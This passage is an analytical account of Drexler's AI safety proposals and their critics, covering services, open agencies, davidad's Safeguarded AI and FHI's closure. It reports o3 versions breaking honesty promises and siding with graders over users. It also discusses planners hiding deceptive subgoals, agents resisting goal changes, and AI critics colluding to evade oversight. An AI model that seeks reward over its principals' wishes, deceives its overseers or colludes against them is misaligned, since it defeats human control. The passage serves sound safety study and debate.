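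Dai also worried that services that create new dangers might arrive before services that protect against them, because a narrow technical tool may be enough to create a danger while protection may require general reasoning. Forecasting how a new technology will disrupt society, for example, may require general reasoning because history offers little data to learn from and a narrow system could easily miss whatever is new. By the time a general reasoner could make such forecasts, AI would already have produced many risky technologies. Shah did not dispute this.

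### A plan to cure cancer

The two sides came closest to testing their disagreement directly when they discussed a request to cure cancer. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligent system with that task stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, and kidnapping people for experiments. An instruction that mentions only cancer doesn't rule out any of these actions.

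Drexler replied in chapter 28 that nobody would sensibly treat biomedical research as a single task. Some AI systems would model cells or run experiments, and others would compare proposals and allocate money. Physicians, patients, regulators and legislatures would keep their roles. The law already requires human oversight of much of this work, so he counts oversight as part of the task. AI systems could make that oversight more effective by describing the likely human consequences of each proposal and predicting which proposals people would object to. A plan that involved kidnapping would have to pass these checks as well as review by the people and institutions involved.

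Dai imagined someone asking a single planning service for the whole plan. The service is bounded because it stops after delivering the plan. Yet the plan might involve human extinction and deceiving anyone who could prevent it. A person who read the plan would reject it, but Dai supposed that someone in a hurry to build an agent had removed human review and sent the plans straight to machines.

Shah answered that the dangerous subgoals would now be in the plan, where people could find and fix them more easily than in the planner. They could also ask the planner to interpret the request sensibly rather than literally. He admitted he could not really say why the problem felt easier in this form. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, first thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give any software. After rereading chapter 27, he concluded that senior decision-makers would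 have such planners and would restrict access to them. That depends on responsible organisations developing the technology well before anyone else, an assumption McCluskey called one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

Limiting how long a planner runs does not limit the effects of its plan, since a program could spend ten minutes on a plan that takes twenty years to carry out. Drexler's division of labour protects people who adopt it, and he treats unsafe development as a problem of bad actors. But in Dai's example, a builder could develop an unsafe system out of impatience, without any bad intent.

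### What language models changed

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after the report came out. In 2023 Drexler reassessed his chapters. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and acknowledged that a single general model could instead translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this undercut chapter 13 significantly, though not decisively. Chapter 12 also looked weaker, because general agents now seemed easier to build than he had supposed, and he expected people to build them even though services had reduced the need.

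Language models had in effect resolved his question about end-to-end training. Predicting the next word provides the same measure of success for text about driving, physics or anything else, so a single network can learn from all of it.

Drexler maintained that his model still described AI well at an abstract level. He argued that generality even helps specialisation, since developers can fit a general model to a role with extra training or a written prompt. He also knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be safer or more valuable than equally capable arrangements of task-focused ones. In June 2025 he went further in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, and described even being a generalist as a specialised role. Ngo had complained in 2019 that "service" was a fuzzy notion, and this use of "specialised" has the same problem. If a generalist counts as a specialist, it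 is hard to imagine a system that would count against the model.

General-purpose models now work as agents. Given a goal, they write and run programs, use other software and correct their own mistakes over many steps. Developers often give the model tools and sometimes combine it with other models, but one large network usually does most of the reasoning. Shah's forecast about integration has therefore held up better than Drexler's, though that doesn't settle whether such systems have goals of their own.

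### Do AI systems want anything?

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler argues that people expect intelligent machines to want to survive because every intelligence they have known came from biological evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that fail to maintain themselves do not pass on their genes. AI developers select parameters, network designs and training methods for how well they perform tasks, not for the system's own survival. Drexler compares this to breeding cattle or dogs for usefulness at the expense of fitness in the wild.

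Drexler calls the usual result "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. It can reason about goals, including survival, without adopting them. He adds that Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence covers only systems that pursue final goals, a condition that many later discussions omit.

The essay's title claims more than the essay does. Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave as though they want things because of reinforcement learning, economic pressure, or training on text by people who seek power and long life. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks that developers and governments can address it, since it depends on particular conditions and design choices. But those conditions are now normal, because language models learn from human text and competing companies train them with reinforcement learning. The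 essay makes a good case that intelligence does not require drives of its own, but a much weaker case that the systems companies build will lack them.

Drexler's main fear in 2025 was that AI systems would become so good at pleasing people that they would erode human judgment and agency. On this point he had moved towards one of his critics, Dai, who complained in 2019 that the report gave only three short paragraphs to the ways AI might expose human weaknesses.

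### Training and the pursuit of reward

Reinforcement learning now offers the most direct evidence about goals. In chapter 18, Drexler describes rewards as signals that a training program uses to adjust a network, rather than something the network values. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, for example, researchers had to keep adjusting the scores from different games to make them useful for training, and could not just add them up as one measure of utility. Drexler concluded that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that seek reward, and in 2023 he still held that language models do not seek it. But he warned that a system trained to make money online might crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices.

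This is hard to test, because a model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns reward will behave identically as long as the developers reward what they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and gave the two copies opposite claims. If the copies then behave differently, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

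They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one test the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

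| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded completion did not make it less honest. Telling it that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect. Its good behaviour in that case seems to have depended on the reward, since OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite.

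In a wider set of 14 coding tests, the model also sided more with the grader against users or developers as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so later versions are unlikely to have simply been more easily swayed by documents.

Chapter 18 still holds as a claim about what reinforcement learning must do, but it is less reassuring about what reinforcement learning does in practice. The results come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not establish how the released model behaves. They also leave open Shah's question about long-term goals. A model that seeks a high score on its current task may have no plans beyond that task. Højmark and colleagues count it as reward-seeking whether it seeks the score as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

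Their work also casts doubt on Drexler's hope that developers can train such tendencies away. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as a well-intentioned one, so training does not penalise it. The researchers expect the problem to grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning, because predicting what the grader will reward is useful in almost every training task.

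The variety of those tasks may matter as much as the amount of training. Suppose developers divide a fixed amount of training equally among 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets a hundredth of the training, while guessing what the grader wants can pay off in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. On logarithmic scales the boundary is roughly a straight line, so the starting probability *p* that reward-seeking needs in order to win falls as a power of the diversity *D*:

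$$p \approx \frac{C}{D^{k}}$$

where *C* and *k* are positive constants.

If real training behaves like this simplified model, that supports part of Drexler's original advice. A general strategy for pleasing graders is of little use to a system that learns only to translate, but much more useful to a general-purpose agent that trains on many kinds of task.

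## Open agencies and the institute's last years

By 2023 general-purpose language models had made much of the forecast in Drexler's 2019 report outdated, and he turned its advice about how to build AI into a design. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he proposes that organisations use AI for large projects much as they already use people. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out. He calls this an open agency, in contrast to an opaque unitary agent that does all of this internally.

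One large general model could in principle fill every AI role in the design, so the AI systems do not have to be specialised. The design therefore does not depend on AI developing as the collection of services that Drexler described in 2019.

### From a goal to a finished factory

Drexler started from how people use language models and image generators. They can get many different outputs from one prompt, and they discard most of them. He thought AI systems could produce plans in the same way. For example, a user planning a trip can ask for several itineraries, choose one, and let software make the bookings. He argued that this pattern also works for much larger tasks, such as building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug. He did not work through any of these examples, but a factory can illustrate how the roles would fit together.

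Suppose a government wants to build a vaccine factory. Officials write a prompt that gives the number of doses they need, the budget and the deadline, perhaps with an existing factory as a model. Several AI systems return twenty plans, some for one large plant and others for small plants near hospitals. Other AI systems then look for faults. One checks the costs, another the contamination risks, and a third the effect on the local water supply. They can reject any plan that is badly explained. The officials read the best few plans alongside the criticisms, ask for changes, and choose one.

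Separate systems then do limited jobs, such as designing the ventilation or ordering equipment, each with its own budget and deadline. The work goes ahead in small steps. Officials might release money for the foundations only after an independent survey of the site. If the ground is soft, the planning systems produce new options and the officials choose again. No single system does all of the deciding, building and reporting on whether the work went well.

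Giving the same goal to a unitary agent would look quite different:

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Belong to the agent, and may come to include gaining power | Come from people, as prompts |
| Plans | Stay inside the agent, possibly in secret | Appear in writing, in competing versions |
| Actions | One agent acts, possibly against opposition | Several systems do limited jobs in small steps |
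| Control | People face a powerful agent that may deceive them | Independent systems check results, and people revise the plan |

People can redirect a planning model with a new prompt, whereas a unitary agent may resist having its goal changed. They might also have only one chance to set the goals of a dominant agent, but they can keep correcting an open agency. Drexler accepts unitary agents for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving or playing board games. He argues that merging planning, management and auditing into one process in a large project would have significant drawbacks and would only appear to simplify it.

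The human role is harder than the travel example suggests. A traveller can judge an itinerary, but no official can personally check every page of a factory plan. The officials would have to rely on the AI critics, so the design's safety depends heavily on how good and independent those critics are.

### Fitting language models to roles

A companion article, *Role Architectures* (2023), applies the idea to language models. Drexler wrote it shortly after GPT-4's release. Users had recently provoked threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and found prompts that made ChatGPT ignore its rules. He thought these failures came largely from offering one system to the whole public for every purpose. It is easier to make a model do acceptable work in one role, with known inputs and a limited set of actions, than to make it behave well in all circumstances.

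He saw both promise and danger in language models. He argued that a model trained only to predict text has no preference about the state of the world, but that it can imitate the AI systems that try to take over in many of the stories it was trained on. He also noted that further training with human feedback might give a model strong preferences of its own. Companies have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, so that qualification matters more now than in 2023.

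One of Drexler's safeguards is to make tasks episodic. Each job starts from the same fixed model, which keeps no memory of earlier jobs, and ends when the model delivers its output. Even a short job can produce a twenty-year plan. In 2019, Wei Dai had worried that a planner might stop on schedule but leave behind a disastrous plan. Drexler's answer is to subject plans to criticism and human choice before carrying them out step by step.

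Some jobs do need memory. An engineering system might add its designs to a library for later systems to use, and a mistake or a hidden message could then pass from one job to the next. *Role Architectures* therefore recommends storing information in a form people can audit, so they can see where it came from and who has used it. Drexler concedes that this may make the systems less capable.

Drexler considers fault tolerance arguably the most important safeguard. He expects individual systems to make serious mistakes from time to time, so he limits how much depends on any one proposal or action and relies on the arrangement to catch the mistakes. Suppose each of *n* critics has a probability *q* of missing a harmful flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is

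$$q^{n}$$

If five critics each miss one flaw in five, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a given flaw is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the five are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance stays at 1 in 5. *Role Architectures* points out that similar roles may need only different prompts, which makes critics easy to add. But critics that differ only in their prompts tend to have the same blind spots, so they offer much less protection than their number suggests.

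Drexler also answers the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple, general methods in AI have repeatedly beaten elaborate structures designed by people. He replies that the lesson applies to building models, not to organising their work. Even a model that can do every task need not do them all from a single prompt, and it can help design the division of labour. This is a good answer to the technical objection, and it avoids his earlier dispute with Shah about whether the models themselves would be modular. The commercial objection is harder to answer. Extra AI checks use only computing time, as he says, but human choice takes people's time, and companies now sell agents that plan and act over many steps with little human involvement.

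Drexler had already proposed a way for AI systems to store and share knowledge that people could inspect. *Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) introduced the idea, and a longer FHI report, *QNRs*, developed it. A QNR, or "quasilinguistic neural representation", replaces words with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and grammar with a graph of links between them. AI systems could use this language to build a shared library that would hold knowledge in separate entries instead of spreading it through a model's parameters. A reader who commented under *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* thought the proposal would make AI easier to understand, while perhaps modestly speeding up its progress. The reader had failed to persuade many people to read the report, which is long and difficult.

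### Davidad's open agency architecture

David Dalrymple, a mathematically minded software engineer known as davidad, published a proposal with a very similar name in December 2022, before Drexler's article appeared. The discussion site LessWrong credits both men with the idea on its topic page, *Open Agency Architecture*, but Drexler's design relies on several systems checking one another's work, while davidad's relies on mathematical proof.

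The proposal by davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, begins with a formal model of the world, which AI systems help scientists to write and which people fully understand. Because nobody can be sure that one model is right, he uses a whole set of them. Stakeholders state in the language of the model which outcomes they want to avoid. An AI system then searches for a policy *π*, a rule for choosing actions, and a separate program must prove that

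$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon$$

for every model *M* in the set, where *ε* is the highest risk that people will accept. Nobody has to trust the system that found the policy, because a flawed policy would fail the proof. The weak point is the world model. If reality differs from every model in the set, the proof guarantees nothing, and davidad admitted that his hopes for a sufficiently accurate model that people could understand were speculative.

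Davidad took the plan to ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, where it became a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. By March 2024 he considered his original draft largely out of date. ARIA had intended to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but it cancelled the competition because general models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The growing abilities of general models had also been a problem for Drexler's forecast of specialised services. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Nora Ammann has since taken over as director and davidad is now a technical adviser. The programme now builds tools that help AI agents prove software correct, and applies them mainly to cybersecurity.

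### Too weak to matter, or too strong to trust

In the discussion under davidad's proposal, a participant quotes an objection from "Nate [replying to Eric Drexler]". The quotation comes from an imaginary conversation that Nate Soares published in July 2022, in which he wrote both his own lines and those of an "Imaginary Eric". Soares warned readers that he had probably misunderstood some of the people he was imagining. He was answering Drexler's services model, since the article on open agencies did not exist yet.

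Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, argues that if AI is divided into services, either the services will lack whatever makes intelligence powerful and achieve nothing important, or one of them will be powerful enough to contain the whole alignment problem. He expects AI systems to go through a "sharp left turn", when their abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but their good behaviour does not. In his view, putting such a system in a compartment and calling it a service would not make it safe.

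Drexler answers the charge that the parts must be too weak by saying they can be as capable as anyone likes. In the open agency article he writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A reply under davidad's proposal disputes the quotation on the same grounds, noting that nothing in Drexler's argument about collusion requires limits on intelligence. Drexler also accepts that a powerful planning system might be badly aligned, but in an open agency it could only submit a plan for critics to examine. He is therefore trying to contain the alignment problem rather than solve it. This can work only if the critics can recognise a dangerous plan and do not help the planner hide it.

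Soares also objects that there would be too little time, because he expects systems without such restrictions to become overwhelmingly powerful before people with restricted ones can make the world safe. Drexler agrees that an open agency must deal with dangerous agents that other people build, and that stopping them may require cooperation that is hard to achieve. He does not show that there would be enough time, a gap Dai also found in the 2019 report. Davidad accepts that his own plan bypasses the central problem, and he intended it as a stopgap while researchers look for a permanent solution.

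### Whether the parts would collude

In chapter 20 of the 2019 report, Drexler argues that developers can readily prevent superintelligent systems from colluding against people. Many AI safety researchers assumed that such systems would cooperate and in effect become one agent, which would make them useless as critics of one another's work. Collusion becomes harder when the systems have different training and knowledge, hold opposing roles, have few ways to communicate, and share no memory of earlier tasks. It is harder still when one critic can expose the whole scheme. Companies have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, since varied proposals and independent checks also improve the work. Drexler restated the argument in 2022 and again in his newsletter, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

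The usual reply is that systems much more intelligent than people would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain, perhaps by a method no designer had foreseen. Drexler answers that his critics claim collusion is inevitable, and that one workable arrangement without collusion would prove them wrong. An example of a badly designed group that colludes does not refute him.

Drexler is right about the logic, and davidad finds his argument convincing, but adds that preventing collusion takes careful design and many systems. With only two, as in proposals to have one AI debate another, davidad expects collusion to become almost certain as the systems grow more intelligent. But knowing that a safe group of systems is possible does not much help a developer who needs to know whether a particular group is safe. Modern language models also learn from much of the same text, so variety may be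 harder to obtain than Drexler's argument suggests. His conditions also require limits on communication, which developers may struggle to enforce among systems that work over the internet.

### The end of the institute

While Drexler was developing these proposals, FHI was shrinking. It had grown to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy had given it £13.3 million, the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had received until then. In 2020 the Faculty, which FHI was part of, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg writes that much of the money went unspent as a result. FHI depended on steady recruitment because it usually employed researchers on contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. Many of its lead researchers and most promising junior staff left.

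The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

This history comes from the institute's side. Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, admits that his account is not unbiased. He blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and says that the institute's quick, informal way of working did not suit the university's rigid rules. He gives the example of a small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. One administrator jokingly made that amount of work a unit called "the Oxford". But Sandberg also says that FHI put too little effort into its relationship with the Faculty, several times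 misjudged how the university would take its messages, and did not adapt its informal organisation well as it grew.

Drexler's listed affiliation changed before the institute closed. His 2021 paper on machine language lists him at FHI, while the open agency article lists him at the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, although by Sandberg's account the centre had already left the university. Drexler also continued his work on life elsewhere in the universe. In 2021 he, Sandberg and two colleagues argued from the timing of major evolutionary steps on Earth that intelligent life is probably rare.

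In his final report on the institute, Sandberg credits Drexler with improving FHI's thinking about nanotechnology and about engineering and technology in general. He thinks recent progress in AI and protein engineering may make atomically precise manufacturing important sooner than many people expect. He calls *Reframing Superintelligence* influential, and says it showed that there is often little reason to build an agent with goals, and that the alternatives are closer to what engineers and companies tend to build. He thinks Drexler's report, written just before the rise of large language models, "prefigured many of the later developments". Drexler himself judged it less favorably when he reassessed it in 2023.
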